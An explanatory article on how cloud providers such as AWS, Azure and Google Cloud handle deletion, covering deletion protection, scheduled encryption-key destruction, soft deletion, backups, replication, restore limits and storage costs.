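# Scheduled deletion and recovery windows in cloud infrastructure

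## How deletion works in a cloud account

A recovery window is the period after a cloud provider accepts a delete request during which the data can still be recovered. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud build these windows into many services to protect against accidental deletion by customers or faulty software. Some services hide deleted data for a few weeks before destroying it. Others schedule the destruction for a future date and let the customer cancel it until then. Related protections have no waiting period and instead block delete requests until someone changes a setting.

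A cloud account is a customer's rented share of a provider's computers. It holds resources such as databases, storage volumes, virtual machines and encryption keys. It also holds containers that group other resources, which Google calls projects and Microsoft calls resource groups. To create, change or destroy a resource, the customer sends a short message in a fixed format through the provider's application programming interface (API).

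### One request, many senders

AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* documents the call that deletes a database in Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS). The sample request is a single web address containing the names of the action and the database, an instruction to skip the final snapshot (a last copy of the data), and a signature proving that the sender holds valid credentials. The sample reply lists the database's status as "deleting". AWS warns that nobody can cancel or revert the operation once it begins.

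People usually click a button in the provider's web dashboard, type a command in a terminal or run a script, and the tool writes the request for them. AWS also offers all of its dashboard's infrastructure management functions through the API and the command line. On Azure, a layer called Resource Manager receives every request, whichever tool sent it. According to Microsoft, Resource Manager checks the sender's identity and permissions, then forwards the request to the relevant service.

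A safeguard in one tool protects only the people who use that tool. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* tells dashboard users to type "delete me" into a box before they press the button. The command-line and API versions skip this step but require the database's name and a choice about the final snapshot. The deletion protection flag makes delete requests fail until someone turns it off. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it applies in the dashboard, the command line and the API.

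AI agents can now send delete requests too. An AI agent here means a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and API calls itself. In May 2026 AWS made a server for agents generally available. It is built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. According to AWS, one tool on the server executes any of more than 15,000 API operations with the user's existing credentials, and another runs short Python scripts that chain several calls together. A delete request sent through the server has the same effect as one sent from the dashboard, but AWS can distinguish the two, so a customer can write a policy that lets a person make changes while restricting the agent to reading.

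### Credentials and their scope

A credential is anything that proves the sender's identity to the provider, such as a password, a long-lived key or a temporary token. That identity has a set of permissions, the credential's scope, which determines what actions the sender may take and on which resources. The provider checks the scope but cannot check the sender's intention, so it accepts a mistaken request from an authorized sender.

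Permissions are often broader than the task needs, partly because they are inherited. Azure has four levels: management groups, subscriptions, resource groups and individual resources. Lower levels inherit the settings of higher ones, Microsoft notes, so someone with permission to delete databases across a subscription can delete every database in it, including those that colleagues add later. Careless drafting of access policies is another cause. AWS says that coding agents relying on their own knowledge write policies "far broader than necessary".

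Separate accounts are a common way to keep test systems away from production, the systems real users depend on. Until recently, a developer who wanted an agent to change accounts had to stop the session, update the credentials and restart the server. In June 2026, AWS removed those steps (AWS, 2026). The agent now names a profile with each command and can move between accounts and roles within one session. This is convenient, but a single session can now access everything permitted by any of the profiles the developer has made available to it.

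### Deleting many things at once

Many teams describe their infrastructure in text files and let a program build it, a practice known as infrastructure as code. Terraform, a widely used program of this kind made by HashiCorp, keeps a state file. According to HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state*, this file records the resources that the configuration has created and maps them to the real ones in the cloud.

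`terraform destroy` terminates every resource in a Terraform state and leaves resources outside it alone. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* gives an example with one virtual machine and one network. Terraform lists what it will destroy, warns that "There is no undo", and accepts only "yes" as confirmation. Deleting the machine takes 16 seconds, and deleting the network takes another 37. Google Cloud does not allow the deletion of a network that still has resources in it, which might slow down a person working by hand, but Terraform works out the dependencies and deletes the machine first.

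HashiCorp's reference page *terraform destroy command* says that users will typically not want to run the command on long-lived production objects. It also describes a preview mode and an option for destroying one named resource with its dependencies. A deletion can also start less visibly. According to HashiCorp, if a developer removes a resource's block from the configuration file and then runs the ordinary `terraform apply` command, Terraform destroys the real resource. If the wrong state file is loaded, the command destroys the wrong infrastructure.

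Providers' own systems can also turn one deletion into many through cascading deletes, in which removing one resource also removes whatever is attached to it. For example, deleting an Azure resource group deletes all the resources inside it. Shutting down a Google Cloud project "acts as a bulk deletion request" for everything tied to that project (Google Cloud, 2024).

A cascading deletion can also delete backups. When a customer deletes an RDS database through the API, AWS by default removes its automated backups immediately afterwards. AWS says it keeps snapshots the customer took manually, automated backups already copied to another region, and any final snapshot the customer requested. To keep the local automated backups, the customer has to say so in the delete request, so the option offers little protection when the request itself is a mistake.

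### Three moments in a deletion

"Deleted" can refer to three moments. The first is acceptance, when the provider agrees to carry out the request. The second is loss of service, when the resource stops working for the people and programs that use it. The third is the point of no return, after which neither the customer nor the provider can restore the data. In an unprotected deletion, all three may happen within minutes of each other, and most protections work by adding time between them.

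Google Cloud deletes a project in stages. After a shutdown request, Google signals the project's services to suspend. Virtual machines stop running, while database tables enter an internal recovery period of up to 30 days. Deletion begins after that period. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, and Google Cloud commits to deleting all of it, including backups, within about 180 days.

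Data that remains during those 180 days is useful only if someone has a working way to restore it, so the period is not a recovery window. Google may destroy the encryption key early, which makes the data unreadable while its bytes are still on the disks. Databases can also leave deleted data behind. *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, by the Netflix engineers Arvind and Liu, describes how the Cassandra database writes a marker when it receives a delete command and clears out the data later in a background process. This delay serves the database's internal workings and does not give customers a way to undo the deletion.

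Sometimes the customer cannot know when a deletion becomes permanent. AWS's API documentation lists automated backups deleted with an RDS database as unrecoverable, but AWS also tells customers who delete a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Contacting support is worthwhile after an accidental deletion, but a recovery plan should not rely on it.

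An invented example shows which steps of a deletion each protection delays. A small online shop keeps its sales in a database named `orders`. At 09:00 on a Monday, a cleanup script meant for a test copy uses valid credentials to request deletion of the real database.

- With no protection, the provider accepts the request at 09:00, the shop's website starts failing, and the data is beyond recovery soon afterwards.
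- With a deletion protection flag on, the request fails. The website keeps running and the script's log shows an error. None of the three moments arrives, unless the script also has permission to turn the flag off and tries again.
- With soft deletion, which hides deleted data but keeps it restorable for a set period (say 14 days), the provider accepts the request and the website fails just as before. The point of no return, though, moves to the Monday two weeks later. Until then an authorized person can restore the database as it stood at 09:00.

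Even with soft deletion, deleting a database causes an outage that lasts until someone notices and restores the database. Many services also let an authorized user purge soft-deleted data, which permanently destroys it before the recovery window ends. A setting called purge protection prevents this.

### Why replication does not help, and what a backup adds

The shop might run a second copy of `orders` that receives every change within a second or so. This is called replication, and it is meant to keep the service running when a machine or data center fails. It is mostly useless against deletion, because the deletion is copied too. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's book on running reliable services, warns that synchronized replicas push an "errant delete" to every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster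 recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) similarly notes that a command to drop a table reaches all the replicas in a running cluster almost instantly.

Both warnings concern deletions inside a database. The script in the example sent its request to the cloud provider, but it could instead have connected to `orders` and deleted every row. The provider would then have received no request to delete a resource, so a flag on the database would not have prevented the loss.

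Some replicas survive a deletion, depending on the product. When a customer deletes a whole RDS database, its read replicas in the same region become independent databases. Amazon's file storage service, S3, does not by default copy a deletion to the replica in another region, according to AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*. The same guide still recommends point-in-time backups alongside continuous replication.

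A backup is a separate copy of the data as it stood at an earlier time, in a form that the application can load again. Engineers judge it by two measures. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its restoration. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data can be lost. AWS's *REL13-BP01 Define recovery objectives for downtime and data loss* defines it as the maximum acceptable time since the last data recovery point, while *RPO*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered. If the shop backs up `orders` at 02:00 each night, restoring the backup after the 09:00 deletion would lose seven hours of sales, while restoring the soft-deleted database would lose none.

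Restoring also takes time. GitLab, which hosts software projects, reported in 2019 that fetching the base copy of its database, about 2 terabytes, took roughly five hours, and that it might then have to replay up to 24 hours of logged changes. For faster recovery, it kept a delayed replica, a copy that applies changes eight hours late. When a user accidentally deleted a label, along with its links to issues and proposed code changes, engineers paused the replica before the deletion reached it. They then let it catch up to just before the mistake, exported the missing records and put them back into the live database. The repair took 90 minutes. RDS now offers delays of up to 24 hours for PostgreSQL databases. AWS's *Using delayed read replicas for Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL disaster recovery* calls this an "undo buffer" that complements backups but does not replace them.

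A delayed replica is useful only if someone notices the loss before the delay runs out, and some losses take far longer to notice. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most challenging involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released. Backups that go back that far can help, unless they were also deleted with the same credential or by the same cascading delete.

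The table sets out the main protections and the moment that each one changes.

| Protection | Moment it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection flag or lock | Acceptance | Delete requests fail until someone turns it off |
| Immutable retention | Acceptance | Storage rules forbid changes and deletions before a fixed date |
| Scheduled deletion | Point of no return | Destruction waits for a set date, and the customer can cancel until then |
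| Soft deletion | Point of no return | The service hides the data but keeps it restorable for a set period |
| Lazy deletion | Point of no return | The storage provider keeps data that the customer's application can no longer reach |
| Purge protection | Point of no return | Nobody can end the recovery window early |
| Delayed replica | Point of no return | A second copy applies each change hours late |
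| Backup | Point of no return | A separate copy preserves an earlier state |
| Ordinary replication | Usually none | The copies receive the deletion too |

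## Scheduled destruction of encryption keys

AWS and Google Cloud require customers to schedule the destruction of an ordinary encryption key rather than destroy it immediately, because destroying a key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable. By contrast, AWS lets customers delete a database with no recovery window.

### Why one key can take so much data with it

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the right key. Many cloud services use two layers of keys. On AWS, the upper layer is a key in the company's Key Management Service (KMS). AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains how such a key protects a virtual disk:

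1. When the customer creates the disk, KMS generates a separate data key for it. AWS stores an encrypted copy of this data key with the disk.
2. When the customer attaches the disk to a virtual machine, AWS uses the KMS key to decrypt the data key and loads the result into the machine's hardware.
3. The hardware uses the data key to encrypt and decrypt everything that passes between the machine and the disk.

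One KMS key can protect the data keys of many disks, files and backups. Once the key is destroyed, nobody can decrypt those data keys, and everything encrypted with them, including backups, remains in storage as unreadable ciphertext. Deletion protection flags on the disks or databases do not prevent this, because the destruction request applies only to the key. Some customers destroy keys on purpose to erase data quickly, a practice known as crypto-shredding.

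Customers can't easily tell in advance how much data they will lose by deleting a key, because AWS doesn't record how many pieces of data they have encrypted under it. Keeping a copy of the key often doesn't make the data recoverable. Customers can import their own key material (the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt data), but AWS ties each ciphertext from an ordinary symmetric key to that KMS key, so a new KMS key made from the same material cannot decrypt the old data.

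### How AWS schedules a deletion

To schedule a key's destruction, a customer sends a request that specifies the key and, optionally, a waiting period. On AWS, this period can be 7 to 30 days and defaults to 30, according to the *ScheduleKeyDeletion* API reference. The actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer than the customer requested.

According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, dashboard users see a warning with the number of selected keys that were recently used and the date each key was last used. They must then tick a box to confirm. A script that calls the API directly skips the warning and the confirmation.

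Once AWS accepts the request, the key enters a state called "pending deletion", and requests to encrypt or decrypt with it start failing almost immediately. Administrators can still view the key, edit its access policy and cancel the deletion, but they cannot re-enable the key directly or schedule its deletion again. To shorten the wait, they have to cancel the deletion and schedule a new one, with a new wait of at least seven days.

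A customer can delete imported key material without deleting the KMS key itself, which makes the key unusable with no waiting period. AWS describes this step as reversible because the customer can import the material again, but that is possible only if someone kept the original.

Users can cancel a key's scheduled deletion until the waiting period ends. After a cancellation, the key is disabled, according to aws-elixir's *AWS.KMS*, a programming library that reproduces AWS's API descriptions. Someone has to enable it separately before the affected services can recover.

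According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026), identities with full administrator access can already both schedule and cancel key deletions, so they can easily undo a deletion scheduled by mistake. However, an intruder with the same access could schedule a deletion and edit the key's policy to try to stop others from cancelling it.

When a customer copies an AWS encryption key into other regions, the original is called the primary key and the copies are called replicas. AWS will not delete a primary key while any replica exists. If a customer schedules the primary for deletion anyway, it becomes unusable at once, but its waiting period begins only after AWS has deleted the last replica. Replicas and primary keys each have a waiting period of at least seven days, so deleting a primary key with replicas takes at least 14 days. If nobody deletes the replicas, the primary can remain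 unusable but undeleted indefinitely. A mistakenly deleted replica is easier to replace, because the customer can make a new one from the primary.

### Logs, alarms and policies

AWS writes a log entry when someone schedules a key for deletion and another when the key is deleted. These entries help only if somebody reads them, so AWS also explains how to set up alerts.

AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes how to combine three AWS services to detect attempts to use such a key, with a filter that searches the logs for the relevant error message. The customer has to set up the alarm in advance. The resulting email reports only that the alarm has gone off, so the recipient has to search the log to find out which key is involved.

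AWS describes another alert that sends an email as soon as a key becomes disabled or pending deletion. This alert is better suited to rarely used keys because it works even if nothing tries to use the key during the waiting period. AWS has also published a setup that automatically cancels scheduled deletions, but it would cancel intended deletions as well as mistaken ones.

Customers can also restrict the original request with a policy condition that sets a minimum waiting period. AWS's example policy rejects any request with a window of 21 days or less, which leaves 22 to 30 days. A minimum helps guard against careless scripts, since the sender of the request otherwise chooses the length of the wait.

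In April, AWS (2026) added a condition that blocks the deletion of recently used keys, along with the record of each key's last use. A sample policy from AWS blocks the deletion of any key used in the past 365 days. In most regions, however, AWS only began tracking use on April 23, 2026. If a key has no recorded use, the 365 days run from that date or from the key's creation, whichever is later. A key with this policy therefore cannot be deleted in those regions until late April 2027, even if nobody has used it for years.

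The sample policy also prevents people from disabling a recently used key, which conflicts somewhat with AWS's advice to disable a key as a test before deleting it. To keep that option, a customer could apply the condition only to deletion.

### How Google Cloud's rules differ

Google's Cloud KMS stores key material in numbered versions of a key, and customers destroy one version at a time. Data encrypted with the other versions remains readable. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives a default wait of 30 days, during which the customer can restore the version. As on AWS, the version cannot be used during the wait and is restored in a disabled state.

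Google Cloud allows a wider range of waiting periods than AWS. Its *Key version states* lists a minimum of 24 hours and a maximum of 120 days, though keys that accept only imported material can have no waiting period. The default appears to have been much shorter in the past, because Thales' *Scheduling Destruction of a Google Cloud Key Version*, a guide to a key management product, puts destruction 24 hours after the request.

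The more important difference is who chooses the waiting period. On AWS, whoever requests the deletion sets it each time, while on Google Cloud, whoever creates the key sets it permanently. A mistaken script on Google Cloud therefore cannot shorten the waiting period, but a team that gave a test key 24 hours cannot lengthen it when the key ends up protecting production data.

An organization can raise the minimum waiting period before destruction for its new keys to between 7 and 120 days. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* also describes a rule that requires someone to disable a key version before anyone can schedule its destruction. If the organization gives the permissions for those two steps to different people, no single credential allows both. This separation requires custom roles, and it protects against a faulty script only if the script lacks access to both credentials.

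### Failure as a warning

Both providers disable a key when its destruction is scheduled and destroy it later. Disabling the key can cause an immediate outage, but someone can still fix it by restoring the key. If the key kept working until the destruction date, nothing would go wrong during the wait, and everything that depended on the key would fail after it could no longer be recovered.

Camunda, a company that hosts business-process software, lets customers supply their own AWS keys. According to Camunda's *Key state behavior*, a customer's cluster becomes inaccessible if the key is disabled, and the company cannot recover the data if the key is permanently deleted. A customer who schedules a key for deletion by mistake finds out through an outage, while the data is still recoverable.

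A customer retiring a key can run the same test without a deadline by disabling the key first. A key can stay disabled for years, whereas a scheduled deletion goes ahead on its date unless somebody cancels it. Google Cloud recommends disabling the key version, watching the logs for failed requests and only then scheduling destruction. For a process that runs quarterly, it advises waiting until the process has completed successfully with the key disabled. AWS gives similar advice.

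### What the warning misses

Some resources keep working after the key becomes unusable. The virtual disk described above, for example, doesn't need to contact KMS while it remains attached to a machine, because the hardware already holds the data key. AWS notes that a production disk can run this way for months or years. According to AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key*, even deleting the KMS key does not disrupt an attached disk. Problems begin when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again.

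In that case the whole recovery window can pass without an error. The record of last use won't show the problem either, because it covers only operations inside KMS. The running machine can read the data until the disk is detached, so an administrator who notices the problem before then may have time to copy the data to a new disk under another key.

With public-key encryption, people can keep encrypting messages during the waiting period and even after the key is deleted. They use the public half of the key, which may be on computers anywhere, while AWS holds the private half, which is needed to decrypt the messages. They get no error, and AWS's alarm cannot detect this use, but nobody will be able to read the messages once the private half is gone.

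Old data can also depend on a key that a team believes it has replaced. Microsoft describes an Azure database whose owner had switched to a new key. Sixteen days later, parts of its transaction log (the running record of changes) still used the old one. The database was lightly used and sometimes inactive, so it was slow to start new sections of the log. A seven-day wait starting at the switch would have ended while the old key was still in use.

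### The odds of catching a rare use

A longer window is more likely to include the key's next use. If a job uses the key every *T* days and the deletion request arrives at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the next use falls within a window of *W* days is *W*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1.

The online shop from the earlier example might encrypt its old sales records and have an accounting job that reads them every 30 days. If someone schedules the key for deletion with a seven-day window, the chance that the job fails while the deletion can still be cancelled is 7/30, or about 23%. With a 30-day window, it is 100%. If the job runs only once a year, for the shop's tax return, the chance is about 8% even with a 30-day window.

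| How often the job uses the key | 1-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window | 120-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 3% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 1% | 8% | 33% | 100% |
| Every 365 days | 0.3% | 2% | 8% | 33% |

Of the four windows in this table, AWS allows only 7 and 30 days, while Google Cloud allows all four. AWS's sample policy, which sets an effective minimum of 22 days, would raise the chance for the monthly job from 23% to at least 73%.

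These figures are only the chance that a use fails during the window. Someone also has to notice the failure, trace it to the key and cancel the deletion. If that takes *r* days, the failure must happen in the first *W* − *r* days of the window. For the monthly job with a seven-day window and a two-day response, the chance of a failure that early is 5/30, or about 17%, rather than 23%.

The timing of the request may not be random either, because people often clean up after finishing a piece of work. If the shop's accountant schedules the key for deletion the day after the monthly job runs, the next use is 29 days away, and a seven-day window will end before then.

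Sharing a key between jobs makes it more likely that someone will notice the scheduled deletion in time, because one failed job can provide the warning that saves all of the data. With ten unrelated yearly jobs, the chance that at least one runs during a 30-day window is about 58%, compared with 8% for one job. The warning helps least when a key protects a single forgotten archive.

### Keys rescued and databases lost

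Published cases of keys rescued during a recovery window, or lost after one, are hard to find. The clearest examples come from Microsoft's Azure, whose Key Vault service can keep deleted keys recoverable through soft deletion. AWS and Google Cloud explain in their guidance how to reverse a deletion but give no figures for how often customers do it. The argument for a compulsory wait therefore rests mostly on how it is designed to work rather than on records of its results.

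Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes one attack in which an extortion group broke into a large enterprise with several subsidiaries and moved from its internal network into its cloud accounts. *Storm-0501 deploys cloud-based ransomware*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the attackers deleted snapshots, storage accounts and backup containers in bulk. Where deletion failed, they encrypted the data with a key in Key Vault and then deleted the key. Wiz credits soft deletion with mitigating this last step. The key could be recovered, but the attackers had already done a lot of damage by other means.

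An administrator may have more work to do after recovering a key. According to a Microsoft support article on encrypted Azure databases, an administrator who restores a key after 30 minutes must also make the database server retry and revalidate the key.

A recovery window on a key does not protect the data from software that deletes it as soon as the key seems to be missing. The Register (2019) reported that an automated Azure process had deleted customers' databases during a network failure. Microsoft had designed the process to run when customers removed their keys from Key Vault. Microsoft restored the databases from copies less than five minutes old, but customers lost the transactions made after those copies were made. Google Cloud also warns that destroying a key can, in some cases, cause the permanent deletion of the resources encrypted with it.

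## Soft deletion, trash and delayed purging

Soft deletion keeps data recoverable for a limited time after an ordinary delete request, whether or not the person making the request thought about recovery. By contrast, someone who schedules a key's destruction knows that the key won't be permanently destroyed for days. Soft deletion kept a key recoverable after attackers deleted it from Azure Key Vault, and it can also protect files, virtual disks and whole cloud projects.

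### Whose mistake each layer catches

Google's reliability engineers distinguish trash, soft deletion and lazy deletion. A trash folder is part of the product, and users can restore deleted items from it themselves. Gmail's trash, for example, keeps messages for 30 days. In soft deletion, the application marks data as deleted so that users can't see or use it, but support staff can restore it with administrative tools. In lazy deletion, which happens in the underlying storage system, the application can no longer reach the data, but the provider keeps it for up to a few weeks before destroying it.

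According to Google, trash mainly guards against users' errors, soft deletion against developers' errors, and lazy deletion against errors by the provider's own developers. Soft deletion is also a second defense against users' errors, and lazy deletion against errors by outside developers who build on the provider's storage.

Suppose the staff of the online shop manage product photos through a web tool. An employee who deletes the wrong photo can take it out of the trash. If the employee has already emptied the trash, the shop's developer can restore the photo from soft deletion. But if the developer releases faulty code that erases photos without soft-deleting them first, only the storage provider might still have them.

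Google recommends starting soft deletion when a user empties the trash, so that the two recovery windows run one after the other. Trash alone is weak protection against deletions the user didn't make. Hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before using an account for spam, and third-party add-ons can delete data too. Soft-deletion windows are commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days, and Google sees little reason to go beyond 60 because most problems are discovered by then.

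Customers can't rely on lazy deletion, because the provider controls it. In *Restore a deleted cloud storage bucket*, a discussion thread about Google's file storage, a support representative asks for the deletion date, the expected number of files and their total size. The customer must also re-create the container with the same name, region, access settings and storage class. The representative warns that the request needs several levels of approval and that recovery is not guaranteed.

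### Mark, hide, keep, then restore or purge

When someone deletes a key from Azure Key Vault, the service puts it into a deleted state and purges it when the recovery window ends, unless someone recovers it first. Programs can no longer retrieve the key. According to Microsoft, the only operations that still work are listing, recovering and purging it. When someone deletes a whole vault, the service also creates a small stand-in record with enough information to restore the vault.

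Developers can also build soft deletion into their own applications. As Arvind and Liu describe it, the application marks a row as deleted by setting a column, and a background process removes the row later. The rest of the application has to skip the marked rows, so a developer who forgets this in one query will show users data they thought was gone.

Netflix's central deletion service removes rows from the live database and logs a complete copy of each in cheap storage. It keeps the copies for 30 days, although problems usually show up within a week.

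A restore can do damage if it replaces newer data. Netflix gives each restored row a timestamp one millisecond later than the original's, so anything written since the deletion still takes precedence. In Google's Cloud Storage, a restored file replaces any live file with the same name, but the replaced file is soft-deleted, so a person who restores the wrong file can reverse the mistake.

### Why version history and backups are different

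Version history keeps earlier states of a file so that users can undo a bad edit, but it may not help after a deletion. Google found its revision histories useful for recovering from some kinds of corruption but not from most accidental deletions, because some systems delete a file's history along with the file. Google advises applying soft or lazy deletion to the history as well.

Unlike a separate backup, soft-deleted data stays in its original storage system and account, so problems with either can also affect the deleted data. Soft deletion also doesn't protect against faulty software that writes wrong values to a database without deleting anything. Recovering from that requires a backup or a version history.

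### Azure Key Vault

Key Vault holds encryption keys, passwords and certificates. Deleted items and deleted vaults stay recoverable for 90 days by default. The customer can choose any period from 7 to 90 days when creating the vault but cannot change it afterwards.

Once an Azure key vault has soft deletion, nobody can turn it off. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* announced that Microsoft would turn it on for all vaults in February 2025, and the security company Trend Micro reports that it did. Microsoft's documentation still warns that deletion is permanent in a vault without soft deletion, so owners of old vaults may want to check that theirs have it.

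Restoring a deleted vault requires permission to create vaults in the same resource group. The vault's keys and passwords come back with it, but the role assignments that control who may use it and any subscriptions to its event notifications are permanently deleted. After the vault is restored, the shop's programs may still be unable to read its passwords until someone re-creates their access.

A user with a separate permission can purge a deleted vault or key early, unless purge protection is on.

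### Files in object storage

Cloud file storage services call each file an object and keep objects in containers called buckets. Google Cloud introduced soft deletion in March 2024 and turned it on for new and existing buckets. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, the company made it the default because customers ranked accidental and malicious deletion among their top data protection concerns in its surveys.

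The default window is seven days, and customers can set it to anything from 7 to 90 days, or to zero to turn the protection off. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* explains that a new setting applies only to later deletions. If a script sets the window to zero and then deletes objects, those objects are unprotected, but objects deleted earlier keep their original window. Nobody can purge a soft-deleted object before its window ends.

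The protection also covers files that someone overwrites or an automatic cleanup rule deletes. Customers can restore objects themselves, one at a time or in bulk. Restoring a deleted bucket from the dashboard can also restore its contents, but the API and the command line restore an empty bucket, and the customer must then restore the objects separately. Restored objects return in the Standard storage class even if they were in a cheaper one. Access policies on managed folders, which control who may use the files inside them, do not return.

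Restoring a large bucket can use up much of the recovery window. Google Cloud gives a restore rate of roughly 10 million objects an hour, so a bucket with a billion objects would take just over four days. With the default seven-day window, its owner has less than three days to notice the deletion if the restore is to finish in time. Google Cloud recommends a longer window for very large buckets.

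Amazon's S3 relies on version history instead. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* says versioning is off by default. Once customers turn it on for a bucket, they can suspend it but never fully remove it. An ordinary delete request then adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the object's current version. Anyone who requests the file gets a "not found" error, as AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains, but the earlier versions remain.

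AWS tells customers to undelete the file by deleting the marker, using the marker's version ID. If the request instead gives the ID of a version that holds data, it permanently deletes that version. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* says that Amazon generally cannot recover deleted versions. Versioning therefore protects against a script that deletes files by name but not against one that deletes every version. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* includes a short Python example that deletes all versions of an object.

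Emptying a bucket that has versioning on is more dangerous from the dashboard than from the command line. According to AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket*, the dashboard's "Empty" button permanently deletes every version of every object, although the user must first type the bucket's name. The usual command for removing all of the bucket's files only adds delete markers.

S3 versioning keeps old versions until someone deletes them or sets a rule that removes them after a certain number of days. A 30-day rule gives roughly the same protection against ordinary delete requests as a 30-day soft-deletion window.

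AWS added a more conventional form of soft deletion for virtual disks in November 2025. According to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), customers can recover a deleted disk as it stood at the moment of deletion, with its tags, permissions and encryption status. Restoring from a snapshot would lose everything written since the snapshot. Customers must first create a rule that covers all disks or only those with certain tags. An encrypted disk stays encrypted after recovery, so it is of little use if someone has also destroyed its key.

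### Whole projects

Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* says that project owners can restore a deleted project within 30 days, and that Google Cloud emails the person who deleted it and the organization's technical contacts. The email could alert colleagues to a mistake that the person who deleted the project hasn't noticed, provided the organization has kept its contacts up to date.

After the project is restored, someone has to reconnect it to a billing account, which may not be possible for the first few hours. Services can take up to 36 hours to work fully, and some need a manual restart. The components that let users sign in through Google may take one to three days.

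Some of the contents may also have a much shorter recovery window than the project. A bucket with soft deletion lasts for its own window or the project's recovery period, whichever is shorter. With default settings, its files are therefore recoverable for seven days, even though the project is recoverable for 30. Extending the bucket's window to 90 days would raise this to only 30 days. Buckets without soft deletion may disappear immediately.

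Google Cloud's documentation has been inconsistent on this point. A copy of *Soft delete* on the company's Chinese documentation site says that soft deletion cannot restore any buckets from a deleted project. In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, Arine describes deleting a seemingly unused project and finding out two weeks later that a website was still loading pictures from it. Restoring the project brought back some of its resources, but not the bucket. A seven-day recovery window on the files would explain the loss.

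| Service | Default window | Range | Who can restore | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days, fixed when the vault is created | Users with a specific permission | The vault and its contents, but not role assignments or event subscriptions |
| Google Cloud Storage | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | The customer | Objects, in the Standard class; the API restores the bucket and its objects separately |
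| S3 versioning | Off | No time limit unless a rule sets one | Users allowed to delete the marker | The object and its earlier versions |
| AWS Recycle Bin for disks | Off | Set by the customer's rule | The customer | The disk with its tags, permissions and encryption status |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days | Fixed | Project owners | Most resources, but not the billing link; files may be gone after 7 days |

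### What it costs to keep deleted data

Once a soft-deletion policy has run for one full window, the amount of deleted data still in storage equals the amount deleted each day multiplied by the window's length in days. A company that deletes 2 terabytes a day would hold 14 terabytes of deleted data with a seven-day window and 180 terabytes with a 90-day window.

Google Cloud and AWS both charge for this data as if it were live. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, close to the prices given by Google Cloud and AWS (2026), the company would pay about $280 a month for the seven-day window and $3,600 for the 90-day one. With S3 versioning and no cleanup rule, the old data would keep accumulating, reaching 730 terabytes after a year and costing about $14,600 a month.

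In an example from Google Cloud, a customer deletes 100,000 gigabytes over a year. A seven-day recovery window adds about $460, or roughly 2%, to the year's bill. The increase is small because the customer stores its data for months and the window adds only a week.

The percentage increase in storage cost is much higher for short-lived files. If someone deletes a file after *L* days and the service keeps it for another *W* days, the file takes up storage for *L* + *W* days, so its storage cost rises by *W*/*L*.

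| Time before deletion | Extra cost, 7-day window | Extra cost, 30-day window | Extra cost, 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 700% | 3,000% | 9,000% |
| 30 days | 23% | 100% | 300% |
| 365 days | 2% | 8% | 25% |

This is why Google Cloud recommends keeping temporary files in buckets without soft deletion. It also advises customers to rename files with a dedicated command, because copying a file to a new name and deleting the original leaves them paying for both copies.

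High costs can lead people to give up the protection. Instaclustr, a data platform run by NetApp, announced that it would disable soft deletion on all the Google Cloud buckets created for its customers, calling the feature unnecessary there and an additional cost. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* says that charges for Oracle databases continue during a deleted project's recovery period. Customers can stop the charges by deleting the databases before the project, but then the databases cannot be recovered.

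Costs also depend on what the service stores. Deleted items in Key Vault are mostly free, because Microsoft charges mainly for operations and a deleted key can't be used for any. A 90-day default retention period is easier to justify for a vault of small keys than for a bucket of video files.

### Names that stay taken

A deleted vault's name stays reserved until the recovery window ends or someone purges the vault. The same is true of a deleted key's name within its vault. This can break automated tests that create a vault, delete it and then create another with the same name, because the second attempt fails with a conflict.

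Microsoft suggests that the program purge the deleted vault, wait for the purge to finish and then re-create the vault. This works, but the program then needs permission to purge. If a team uses the same script and credentials in production, one faulty run could delete a vault and permanently destroy it moments later. Giving each test vault a new name would avoid the conflict without the extra permission.

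Cloud Storage has the reverse problem. A new bucket can take a deleted bucket's name, and nobody can then restore the old bucket until someone removes the new one. A team that quickly replaces an accidentally deleted bucket under the same name may therefore delay its own recovery.

Google Cloud never allows the ID of a fully deleted project to be reused. During the 30-day recovery period before full deletion, the project still counts toward the customer's project limit.

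### The duty to erase

During a recovery window, personal data still exists even if the person it describes has asked for its removal. Article 17 of the UK's data protection law, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires an organization to erase personal data "without undue delay" when the right applies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the same requirement. The right has exceptions, such as for records that another law requires the organization to keep.

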